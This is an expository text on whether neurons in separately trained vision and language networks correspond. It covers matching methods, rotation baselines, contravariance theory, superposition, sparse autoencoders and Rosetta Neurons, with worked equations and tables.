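This is good evidence that some neurons match human concepts better than chance would allow, but it doesn't show that another network has the same neurons. Copies of AlexNet trained from different starting weights had similar numbers of concept detectors, but the concepts they detected could differ. Zhou and colleagues also found far fewer detectors in a network with batch normalisation, which they suspect lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

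### Three ways of pairing neurons

To look for counterparts, researchers run the same images through both networks and calculate the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the responses of neuron $i$ in the first network and neuron $j$ in the second. They then need a rule for choosing pairs.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used two rules. In one-to-one matching, every neuron gets its own partner, and the pairing $\pi$ is the one with the highest average correlation:

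$$s_{\text{one}} = \max_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

In matching with repetition, which they call semi-matching, each neuron in the first network simply takes the most similar neuron in the second, even if another has already taken it:

$$s_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i=1}^{N_x}\max_{j} r_{ij}$$

Here are invented correlations between two layers of three neurons. The first layer has two ladybird neurons and the second has only one.

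| First network | Ladybird | Fur | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ladybird 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Airliner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With repetition, both ladybird neurons have the same partner, and the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3, or 0.80. With one-to-one matching, the second ladybird neuron has to be paired with the fur neuron, so the score is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3, or 0.67. Matching with repetition also depends on the direction, and the score is 0.67 if the second network's neurons are matched to partners in the first.

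One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction by letting a neuron divide itself among several partners:

$$s_{\text{soft}} = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y}, \quad P_{ij}\ge 0$$

$P_{ij}$ is the share of the total match that goes to the pair $i$ and $j$. All neurons in a layer have equal shares, which must be fully assigned. If we delete the fur neuron from the second layer, each neuron in the first layer has a share of one third, and each of the two left in the second has a share of one half. The first ladybird neuron's whole share goes to the other ladybird neuron. Half of the second's share also goes there, and the other half has to go to the airliner neuron. The score is 0.68. When the layers are the same size, soft matching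 gives the same score as one-to-one matching.

The fixed shares keep a sufficiently wide layer from looking similar to everything just because it has a partner for almost any neuron. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-neuron layers with nothing in common and a six-neuron layer that contains copies of all their neurons. When repetition is allowed, the small layers score 0 against each other, yet each scores a perfect 1 against the wide layer. Soft matching gives each small layer a score of 0.5 against the wide one, because half of the wide layer's neurons have no counterpart in the small layer.

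### Four copies of AlexNet

Li and colleagues trained four slightly modified copies of AlexNet on ImageNet. The four networks had almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The table shows how many neurons in one copy had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
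| 5 | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, and others had none. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, hardly changed the pairs. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

The two matching rules agreed for most neurons in the first layer, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for human faces where the other uses five. Five of the six would then be paired with the other network's face filters, and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

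They tested this idea by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted a neuron nearly as well as all 256 did (an error of 0.392 versus 0.372). In the first layer, a somewhat less accurate prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons. Small groups of neurons therefore often correspond even when single neurons don't. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether those layers contain similar groups.

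Li and colleagues didn't compare their correlations with those of a rotated layer, so we can't tell how many of the weaker matches would have arisen with arbitrary axes. Khosla and Williams made this comparison for networks trained on small photographs. They rotated one network's responses gradually and recalculated the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell gradually, both for two copies of ResNet20 and for a ResNet20 compared with a VGG16. It also fell when one network had learned the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and the other the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

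### Rotation tests on ResNets and VGGs

Kapoor and colleagues extended the test to every convolutional layer of larger networks. They trained two copies each of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 on ImageNet, and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100. For each channel, they recorded the value at the centre of the activation map. They then looked for the matrix $M$ that brought one copy's responses $X_i$ as close as possible to those of the other, $X_j$:

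$$\min_M \|X_i - M X_j\|^2$$

They did this three times, with increasingly strict limits on $M$, and measured the correlation between the matched responses on held-out images.

| Permitted mapping | What it can do | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mix the neurons in any proportions | Both layers contain the same information |
| Procrustes | Rotate and reflect the whole layer | Both layers place the images at similar distances from each other |
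| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | Both layers have similar single neurons |

The linear mapping necessarily scored highest because it has the most freedom, but the Procrustes mapping came close. Two copies of a network therefore arrange images in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation. Permutation scores were lower. To test whether these scores were meaningful, Kapoor and colleagues rotated one copy at random and matched the neurons again. The table gives the lowest and highest score of any layer. The last two columns show the range across layers of how much the rotation lowered the score.

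| Network | Unrotated, ImageNet | Rotated, ImageNet | Advantage, ImageNet | Advantage, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

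The percentages that Kapoor and colleagues describe as drops make sense if they are relative to the rotated score, since a correlation can't drop by 202% of its original value and stay positive. On this reading, the neurons in one layer of ResNet18 matched three times as well as random mixes of neurons did.

Random axes still gave a score of 0.581, which on its own would look like strong evidence of shared neurons. Neurons in the same layer often respond together, for instance to strong contrast, so a random mix of them will probably resemble something in the other network. A permutation score should therefore be judged by its distance from the rotated score, not from zero. By that standard, the axes matter a great deal in some layers and hardly at all in others. In at least one layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNet50, the rotation slightly improved the match.

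The results don't depend on training with labels. In two copies of a ResNet50 trained without them, a random rotation lowered the average permutation score by 15%. Using a random position instead of the centre, or using rank correlation, made practically no difference to how alignment changed with depth.

### Depth, training and unfamiliar images

Under all three mappings, the copies were most alike in the earliest layers and became less alike with depth. Neurons in late layers have fewer classes among their top images, so class names describe them best, but a second training run is also least likely to reproduce them. A convincing ladybird neuron in a late layer may therefore be particular to that copy.

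Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the alignment appeared during the first epoch, long before the networks reached their final accuracy. This held both when they compared copies at the same stage of training and when they compared each stage with a fully trained network. They conclude that most of the convergence comes from the images and the architecture, and little from the final solution to the task.

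That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. One epoch includes every labelled photograph in the training set, so the labels could have had an effect by then. The network trained without labels is better evidence for their view, since it also converged in the first epoch. These experiments used the Procrustes mapping, so they show that the arrangement of images settles early, but not whether single neurons do. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity in ResNet50 also changes most in the first epoch.

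Kapoor and colleagues then tested the networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, silhouettes, photographs with false colours and pictures with the texture of one object on the shape of another. Early layers remained about as similar across networks as they had been on ordinary photographs, while deeper layers became less similar. The deeper layers were most alike on the sets that the networks still classified accurately. This test also used the Procrustes mapping, but the result matters for neuron matching because two late neurons could respond alike to ImageNet photographs and differently to drawings, and a probe set of photographs would not reveal the difference.

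### Networks without a common basis

Brown and colleagues also found that the axes matter, but they came to a less favourable conclusion about shared neurons. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and rotated the weighted sums in its first layer, before the nonlinearity. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the network did about as badly as one whose early layers had never been trained. Rotating only one layer also raised the error, and rotating a late layer raised it most.

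This result differs from the one for AlexNet, where retraining recovered almost all the accuracy, because the rotation took place at a different point. Zhou and colleagues rotated the responses after the ReLU, so the next layer could undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated them before the nonlinearity, which then removed information, as in the example with the ladybird on the window.

So a random basis is a bad one. That still leaves room for many good ones, and Brown and colleagues next asked whether separately trained networks choose the same one. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, in versions up to 32 times the normal width, and measured how well the neurons matched:

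$$\max_{p}\sum_{i}\operatorname{Cov}\left(X^1_i,\, X^2_{p(i)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a reordering of the neurons, and $X^1_i$ and $X^2_{p(i)}$ are the responses of two paired neurons. The result, averaged over the layers, stayed nearly constant as the networks got wider. Two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did, except among the narrowest networks.

They also cast doubt on some indirect evidence for shared neurons. If one reorders the neurons of one wide network to fit another and averages the two sets of weights, the merged network can lose less than 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This may not mean that the neurons correspond, because Brown and colleagues found that merging also works better in wider networks without any reordering. Even averaging a trained network's weights with random ones does less damage when the network is wide. Wide networks seem to tolerate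 disturbances well, whether or not their neurons match.

Brown and colleagues did produce a common basis by copying the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, freezing them, and training the rest from new random weights. The later neurons then matched much better, both in a modern convolutional network and in a vision transformer. This suggests that the axes in early layers influence those in later ones, which might be one reason why neurons in separately trained copies match less well in deeper layers.

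### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Kapoor and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks matched | ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 | ResNet20 in several widths |
| Training images | ImageNet and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Measure | Correlation, layer by layer | Covariance, averaged over layers |
| Baselines for the match | Rotated copies and untrained networks | Untrained networks |
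| Rotation | Applied to recorded responses, without retraining | Applied inside a small network, with retraining |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a shared basis. Brown and colleagues looked for a unique basis, with a match close to 1, while Kapoor and colleagues looked for more similarity than random axes would give. A ResNet18's scores of between 0.202 and 0.721 meet the second criterion but not the first.

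The choice of baseline probably matters as well. Untrained networks can match well without having learned anything. Their early layers compute nearly linear functions of the image, and a wide layer has so many random filters that each is likely to resemble one in another random layer. Trained networks could therefore match each other less well than untrained ones do, but still better than they would if one of them were rotated. The results of Khosla and Williams support this. They also used ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that rotation lowered the match. Brown and colleagues didn't rotate one network of a trained pair and match the pair again, which would have been the most direct check.

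Kapoor and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and the trained ones matched better under all three mappings. With the Procrustes mapping, training raised the average score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. The two papers contradict each other on the effect of training, at least for the networks they tested. The measure could explain this, since covariance gives more weight to neurons with large responses, and an average over layers can hide gains in the deep ones.

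Task difficulty is another possible explanation. In all four architectures, the largest advantage of the unrotated axes was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is easier still, and a ResNet20 at 32 times its normal width has far more neurons than ten classes require, so there may be many equally good ways to use them. But image size and training length also differ between these datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

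A low score can also come from neurons that each mix several features in different combinations, a problem Longon and colleagues address directly.

### Finding the corresponding layer

When two networks have different architectures, it also isn't obvious which layers to compare. Kapoor and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another. Each layer's best match was usually at about the same relative depth, with both the Procrustes mapping and soft matching. A neuron halfway through VGG16 is therefore more likely to have a counterpart halfway through ResNet50 than near ResNet50's output.

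Neurons still match better within a family of networks than between families. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) grouped 35 vision models by architecture and training method. With soft matching, the average similarity was higher within groups than between them by 3.59 times the typical spread of the similarities. The gap was 3.95 times the spread with a method that compares only the distances between images. Flexible linear mappings separated the groups less clearly, presumably because they can make almost any two networks look alike.

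Choosing the best match for each layer separately has drawbacks. Several layers can choose the same partner while others have none, and the result depends on which network does the choosing. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply the idea of soft matching twice. They first match the neurons of every pair of layers $\ell$ and $m$, which gives a cost $C_{\ell m}$ that is low when the neurons match well. They then match the layers themselves:

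$$\min_P \sum_{\ell,m} P_{\ell m}\, C_{\ell m}, \qquad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \quad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}, \quad P_{\ell m}\ge 0$$

Let $L$ and $M$ be the numbers of layers in the two networks. For example, if $L = 2$ and $M = 3$, each layer of the shallow network has $1/2$ of the total matching weight, and each layer of the deep network has $1/3$. If the matching preserves layer order, the first shallow layer is matched to the first deep layer with weight $1/3$ and to the second with weight $1/6$. The second shallow layer is matched to the second deep layer with weight $1/6$ and to the third with weight $1/3$. The middle layer of the deep network therefore corresponds partly to both layers of the shallow one.

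Shah and Khosla tested the method on ten pairs of vision transformers of different sizes. They used the matches to predict one network's responses to held-out photographs from the other's responses. The table shows the average correlations over the ten pairs, calculated from their results.

| Method | Neurons only | With a rotation of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer chosen separately | 0.40 | 0.45 |
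| All layers matched together | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Without rotations, matching all the layers together was better for only five of the ten pairs, and the order of the layers was often unclear. With rotations, it was better for all ten, and early layers consistently matched early layers. However, once a layer can rotate, the method pairs the neurons of one network with mixes of neurons from the other, rather than with single neurons. The improvement is evidence that layers correspond, and it suggests that the recorded axes of these transformers have little in common.

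Some of the method's lead may also come from comparing it with a weak alternative. For three pairs, allowing rotations made the separately chosen layers fit worse, although more freedom should only improve the fit to the images used for matching. Overfitting or an imperfect search could be the cause. The method also has to assign partners to every layer, even one with no real counterpart. It is slow because the computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of neurons per layer.

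### Contravariance theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for shared neurons. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other.

Their first theorem applies when two networks' weighted sums are equivalent in two successive layers, meaning a linear mapping plus a constant converts one network's sums into the other's. It states that every neuron the task uses then has its own counterpart in the other network, differing only in scale. A neuron counts as used if its sum is positive for some images and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

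The proof for ReLU networks relies on the kink in the function at zero. As a neuron's sum rises through zero, its output switches from flat to rising, and this kink carries over into the next layer's sums. A linear mapping can stretch or mix these sums, but it can't remove the kink. Two networks that are linearly equivalent on both sides of the ReLU must therefore have their kinks at the same places, so their neurons switch on and off for the same images.

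The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of neurons that match:

$$\text{share of matched neurons} \ge \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $m(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. If the task requires 300 of a layer's 512 neurons, at least 59% of the 512 must have counterparts.

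A second theorem assumes equivalence only at the end of the network and shows, working backwards, that the neurons in each earlier layer must match too. Both networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates the work of others. There are exceptions, but they would have a probability of zero if the weights were drawn uniformly at random. Trained weights aren't drawn this way, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training favours the exceptions, though they see no reason why it should.

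Real networks are never exactly equivalent, so both theorems have versions that allow for small errors. These versions contain constants that nobody has calculated for standard networks, so the theory doesn't predict whether a layer of ResNet18 should score 0.7 or 0.2. It also can't by itself explain why alignment appears in the first epoch, when the networks are still far from solving the task.

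The most doubtful assumption is that trained networks are close to minimal. Amjad and colleagues, for instance, did not need 150 of the 500 neurons in one layer. If the task needs at most 350 neurons there, the theorem guarantees counterparts for no more than 70% of the layer's neurons, and a smaller network might need far fewer. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many superfluous weights and still use most of its neurons. They also argue that the neurons added in larger models must be useful, because larger models keep improving. That is plausible for models trained on very broad tasks, but less so for a very wide network trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest measuring how close networks are to minimal by pruning them or retraining them with narrower layers.

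The theory also bears on a negative result from Kapoor and colleagues, who found that rotation made no difference to the match between two copies of a vision transformer, so the copies seemed to share no axes. They had recorded the class token, a list of numbers that collects information about the whole image. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this was the wrong place to look for shared axes, because the token belongs to the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Their theorems don't guarantee special axes in the residual stream, but they do guarantee them for the hidden units of the MLP blocks. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out matching MLP neurons.

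Even the running total may have slightly special axes, at least in language models. de Varda and colleagues compared the hidden states of one language model with those of others, using matching with repetition. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that appeared in all 12 comparisons. They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, which scored clearly higher than the original axes. One proposed cause of the special axes is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from any rotated ones.

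## Comparing neurons that respond to several unrelated features

Two copies of a network can learn the same features but have neurons that match poorly, because each copy may combine the features differently. One copy might have a neuron for cats and cars where the other has a neuron for cats and boats. Counting the classes that excite a neuron is little help in detecting this mixing, because a neuron that mixes unrelated features looks much like a neuron for one feature that many classes share.

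### Cats, cars and spots

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if features share neurons. This works best when those features rarely appear in the same photograph. Suppose neuron P responds to cats and cars, and neuron Q responds to cats and boats. A cat activates both neurons, a car activates only P, and a boat activates only Q, so later layers can distinguish three features using two neurons. This fails when a car and a boat appear together, because the two neurons respond as they would to a cat.

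ImageNet has five classes of domestic cat and ten classes of car. If P's top 100 images are half cats and half cars, spread evenly over these classes, they cover 15 classes. P's label-based selectivity index is then 0.86 and its multi-faceted degree 0.31. A neuron that responds to dogs' noses would get the same scores if its top images came from 15 breeds in the same proportions.

Even the full class-count vector may not distinguish a neuron that responds to one feature from one that responds to several. Suppose a neuron for spots has 40 ladybirds, 30 dalmatians and 30 leopards as its top images. Another neuron responds to round red shells, white dogs and the faces of big cats, and happens to have the same counts, so the two vectors have a correlation of 1. To tell the neurons apart, one needs images that show spots without the other features, or the other features without spots. A polka-dot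 dress should excite only the spot neuron, and a lion should excite only the mixed one.

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The spot neuron is monosemantic, although its images come from several classes. The distinction depends on how broadly one defines a feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* points out that a neuron excited by cats and dogs responds to one feature if the feature is "mammal" and to two if each species is a separate feature.

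### How mixing lowers a correlation

Longon and colleagues calculated how much superposition can lower the match between two networks that contain the same features. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the strengths of the features in an image. Assume that they are uncorrelated and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A neuron in one network responds only to feature 1, so its response is $z_1$. A neuron in the other network responds equally to $n$ features, including feature 1. The variances of uncorrelated features add up, so the sum of $n$ features has a variance of $n$, and dividing it by $\sqrt n$ brings the variance back to 1. Only the term with $z_1$ varies together with the pure neuron, which gives

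$$r = \operatorname{Cov}\left(z_1,\ \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{\sqrt n}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The correlation is 0.71 for a mixture of two features, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten.

If both neurons mix features, the correlation falls further. Suppose the neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron then shares one of its two features with its best match, so their correlation is 0.5 even though the two networks represent the same features.

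These figures help interpret the permutation scores from separately trained ResNets. The lowest score for ResNet18 was 0.202. If superposition were the only cause, neurons that each mix five features and share one with their partner would produce this score. But the calculation assumes that features are uncorrelated and that responses add up. Cars and roads often appear together, and a ReLU removes part of the sum, so one can't use a correlation to count the features in a real neuron.

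### Toy networks with known features

Longon and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to test whether networks arrange the same features differently. Each example was 64 numbers, one per feature. A feature was zero nine times out of ten and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The networks had to reconstruct all 64 numbers from the activity of only 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the least important one.

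For each size, the researchers trained two networks from different random starting weights. A trained neuron's weights show directly which features it responds to, so the researchers could compare how the two networks arranged their features. They picked out the features that both networks represented well, then matched each neuron to the one in the other network with the most similar weights for those features. Nearly all the best matches had a similarity below 0.5. The networks had learned many of the same features but distributed them differently across their neurons.

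Longon and colleagues then tried to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's responses $x$ as a longer list of rarely active units $z$ and reconstruct the responses from that list:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. For neurons P and Q, an ideal autoencoder would have three units. A photograph of a cat would activate only the cat unit, whose column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ would turn on both neurons.

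Longon and colleagues gave each toy network its own autoencoder with 64 units. They then used soft matching to compare these units instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8. It came close to 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented almost all 64 features. The researchers suspect that the two networks with 8 neurons represented too few of the same features. If so, the lower score is partly correct, because a unit for a feature that the other network lacks should have no counterpart.

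In networks of all three sizes, the autoencoder units also correlated better with the true features than the neurons did. This is the strongest evidence that the autoencoders separated the features, and it requires knowing the true features.

### Deep layers of ImageNet networks

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with two copies of ResNet50 and two of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. They recorded activations in one intermediate and one deep layer for the 50,000 validation photographs.

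| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Autoencoder units matched worse than neurons | Autoencoder units matched better |
| ViT-B/16 | Autoencoder units matched better | Autoencoder units matched better, by a larger margin |

They suggest that deep layers represent complex features that each occur in few images, which makes superposition easier. Neurons in intermediate layers may already be fairly pure, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits there. Separately trained copies may therefore become less alike with depth partly because of how late neurons combine features, rather than because of the features themselves.

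A larger set of sparse units might match better even if it had nothing to do with the network's features, so Longon and colleagues included untrained autoencoders of the same size as a control. They acknowledge that this control can't exclude the possibility that a trained autoencoder constructs new features instead of recovering existing ones, since nobody knows the true features of ResNet50.

Longon and colleagues also used linear regression, which predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. Autoencoder units generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But when both networks had autoencoders, prediction got worse in every case except the toy network with 32 neurons. They attribute this to reconstruction errors on both sides. The same errors presumably affect soft matching, but mixed neurons score so low there that even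 an imperfect autoencoder helps.

Autoencoder units also predicted human brain activity better. For one person viewing photographs in a scanner, predictions improved by 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with the transformer. Results for three other people were similar.

### Which units of a transformer to compare

A transformer has two kinds of number that researchers sometimes call neurons. In ViT-B/16, the residual stream has 768 numbers for each patch of the image. Each MLP block also has 3,072 hidden units, computed as

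$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $h$ is what the block reads from the residual stream and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, usually GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish, as Yamins and Nayebi do, between the MLP's hidden units, which have a privileged basis, and the residual stream, which doesn't because other weights can undo a rotation there. Researchers can therefore compare MLP neurons one by one, but a coordinate of the residual stream may be an arbitrary mixture of features even in a network without superposition.

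This weakens some of the evidence for superposition in transformers. Longon and colleagues recorded the outputs of MLP blocks in ViT-B/16 rather than the hidden units, and those outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream. An autoencoder can undo an arbitrary rotation as well as superposition, so the better match might come from undoing either one. The CLIP units that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found to mix shapes and colours were also MLP outputs.

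Mohan and colleagues used MLP neurons when they needed to follow the same units through training. They showed a CLIP model 720 striped patterns that differed in orientation, stripe width and position. They counted a neuron as orientation-selective if its preference for one orientation was stronger than it was with shuffled orientation labels. During training, the early and middle layers gained such neurons and the deep layers lost them. Earlier layers specialise in orientation, as they do in colour, and ImageNet classes can't capture either.

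### Rosetta Neurons

If independently trained networks mix features in their own ways, a neuron with a close counterpart in another network is less likely to be a mixture. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* studies such neurons, known as Rosetta Neurons. The researchers record every MLP neuron at each image position, align the positions across two models and correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons form a pair only if each is the other's best match across all layers. In the earlier example, where one network has two ladybird neurons and the other has one, only the better ladybird match and the airliner match would count. The remaining ladybird and fur neurons would stay unmatched instead of being forced together.

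The vision models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 600,000 MLP neurons. Each comparison used an image generator and a model from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 or Pixio family. The generator produced 50,000 pictures, split equally among the ImageNet classes, and the other model processed them. In a test with two recognition models, generated pictures yielded about 93% as many pairs as real photographs did, and the two sets of pairs had an overlap of roughly 0.8.

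The number of Rosetta Neurons $R$ grew as a power of the total number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by a half to two thirds. The fits are close ($R^2$ of about 0.99), but each curve for vision models has only three to five points, so other slowly growing functions could fit as well.

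The matching rule doesn't require a high correlation, so some pairs will arise by chance. Two baselines show that chance can't explain the growth in pairs with network size. Untrained networks had few pairs, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When the researchers used trained networks but shuffled the image positions for one of the two models, only 20 to 100 pairs remained, again with no steady rise.

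Larger models often get more training, which could also increase the number of matches. The researchers checked this with pairs of language models trained on the same amount of text. In the smallest model, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) had a counterpart in a copy trained from different starting weights. In the largest, 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) did. The exponent was 0.68, similar to that for the vision models.

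### How selective Rosetta Neurons are

To measure selectivity in vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 pictures that most excited a neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active. They asked it whether a single visual feature explained all the pictures. The instructions allowed features such as stripes or glossy surfaces, so a neuron that responds to spots could count as selective even if its pictures came from many classes. As OpenCLIP models got larger, the share of neurons judged selective rose among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

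In the validation task, GPT-5.4 used its impression of a neuron to predict which of ten new pictures would activate it. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The five correct pictures ranked just below the top 20, and the other five ranked in the bottom half. The task therefore barely tests moderate responses, and a neuron could still respond weakly to an unrelated feature.

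Excess kurtosis, a statistical measure, supports the judgements. It is high when a neuron's input is usually near its average but occasionally extreme, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a rare feature. Excess kurtosis rose with size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed flat or fell for the rest.

The proposed explanation treats neurons as a limited resource. Let $s_r$ be the variance that feature $r$ contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The features are ranked by importance, which falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. The network is assumed to maximise

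$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much purity the network can afford per neuron. The logarithm means that making a mixed neuron purer helps more than making a pure one purer still. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

and features beyond rank $r_0$ have no neuron of their own. With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, the tenth feature has a purity of 99 and the ninetieth only 0.23. If the network has four times as many neurons, $r_0$ doubles to 200 and the purity of the tenth feature rises to 399. More features then have a reasonably pure neuron, and the neurons that were already pure become purer.

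The same theory predicts the correlation between the cleanest neurons for a feature in two networks:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the two purities. A neuron that mixes three features equally has a purity of 1/2, since the other two contribute twice as much variance. Paired with a perfectly pure neuron, it gets $1/\sqrt 3$, the 0.58 that Longon and colleagues derived.

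The theory accounts for both trends, but it doesn't fix the value of $\beta$, so it could fit any exponent below 1. The measured exponents imply values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. DINOv3 is an exception, because its number of Rosetta Neurons doesn't rise steadily with model size. Its training includes an extra constraint on the intermediate layers, which may change how features are distributed.

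Rosetta Neurons appeared at many depths and weren't consistently more common in early or late layers. Simple early neurons therefore aren't the only ones with counterparts, although most neurons in the largest models don't have one.

### When sparse features have a unique solution

An autoencoder's units are a sound basis for comparing neurons only if the neurons' mixed responses determine the original features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) works out when they do for the last hidden layer of a classifier. It assumes that the class labels depend on $n'$ independent combinations of the features, and that training finds the best possible solution.

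| Situation | What the neurons encode |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $n'$ neurons | Usually nonlinear distortions of the features |
| At least $n'$ neurons | Linear mixtures of the features, apart from activity that doesn't affect the class scores |
| Exactly as many neurons as features and combinations, no negative responses, and pressure to keep responses small | One feature per neuron |
| At least $n'$ neurons, and few features active at once | Mixtures that one can separate uniquely if the features overlap little enough |

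The last row requires that, if at most $k$ features are active at once, no combination of up to $2k$ features cancels out across the neurons. This is because, if two different sets of $k$ features produced the same responses, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ features with no response.

Neurons P and Q meet this condition for $k = 1$, because a cat, a car and a boat produce three different patterns. They don't meet it for $k = 2$, because the patterns for a car and a boat add up to the pattern for a cat. No autoencoder could tell from these two neurons whether the photograph shows a cat or a car next to a boat.

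Finding the features is harder than proving that a unique solution exists. In simulations that met the condition, a method that learned the features without labels recovered them with an average correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time. The correlation fell noticeably when more were active. A method given the true features succeeded almost perfectly in all cases, so the information was present, but the unsupervised method didn't fully extract it.

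Ordinary sparse autoencoders may do worse. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't know whether the learned features overlap little enough for a unique solution. It also argues that the usual encoder, a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, is too weak to find the solutions the theory covers.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an autoencoder produces a reconstruction even when its assumptions are wrong. For example, each unit stands for one direction, but some networks represent a quantity along a curve, which an autoencoder would split into separate pieces. A larger autoencoder gives more candidate features but doesn't show that the network uses them.

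A practical check is to repeat the decomposition. Choi and colleagues fitted 12,288 sparse units to CLIP three times from different random starts. A unit for animals in close contact matched units in the other two runs with similarities of 0.75 and 0.79, and a unit for hearts and romance had matches at 0.90 and 0.70. These are selected examples, but they roughly indicate the highest similarity to expect between different networks. If a feature's similarity is only 0.75 across two decompositions of the same model, a similar value for two different models could mean that they share the feature completely.

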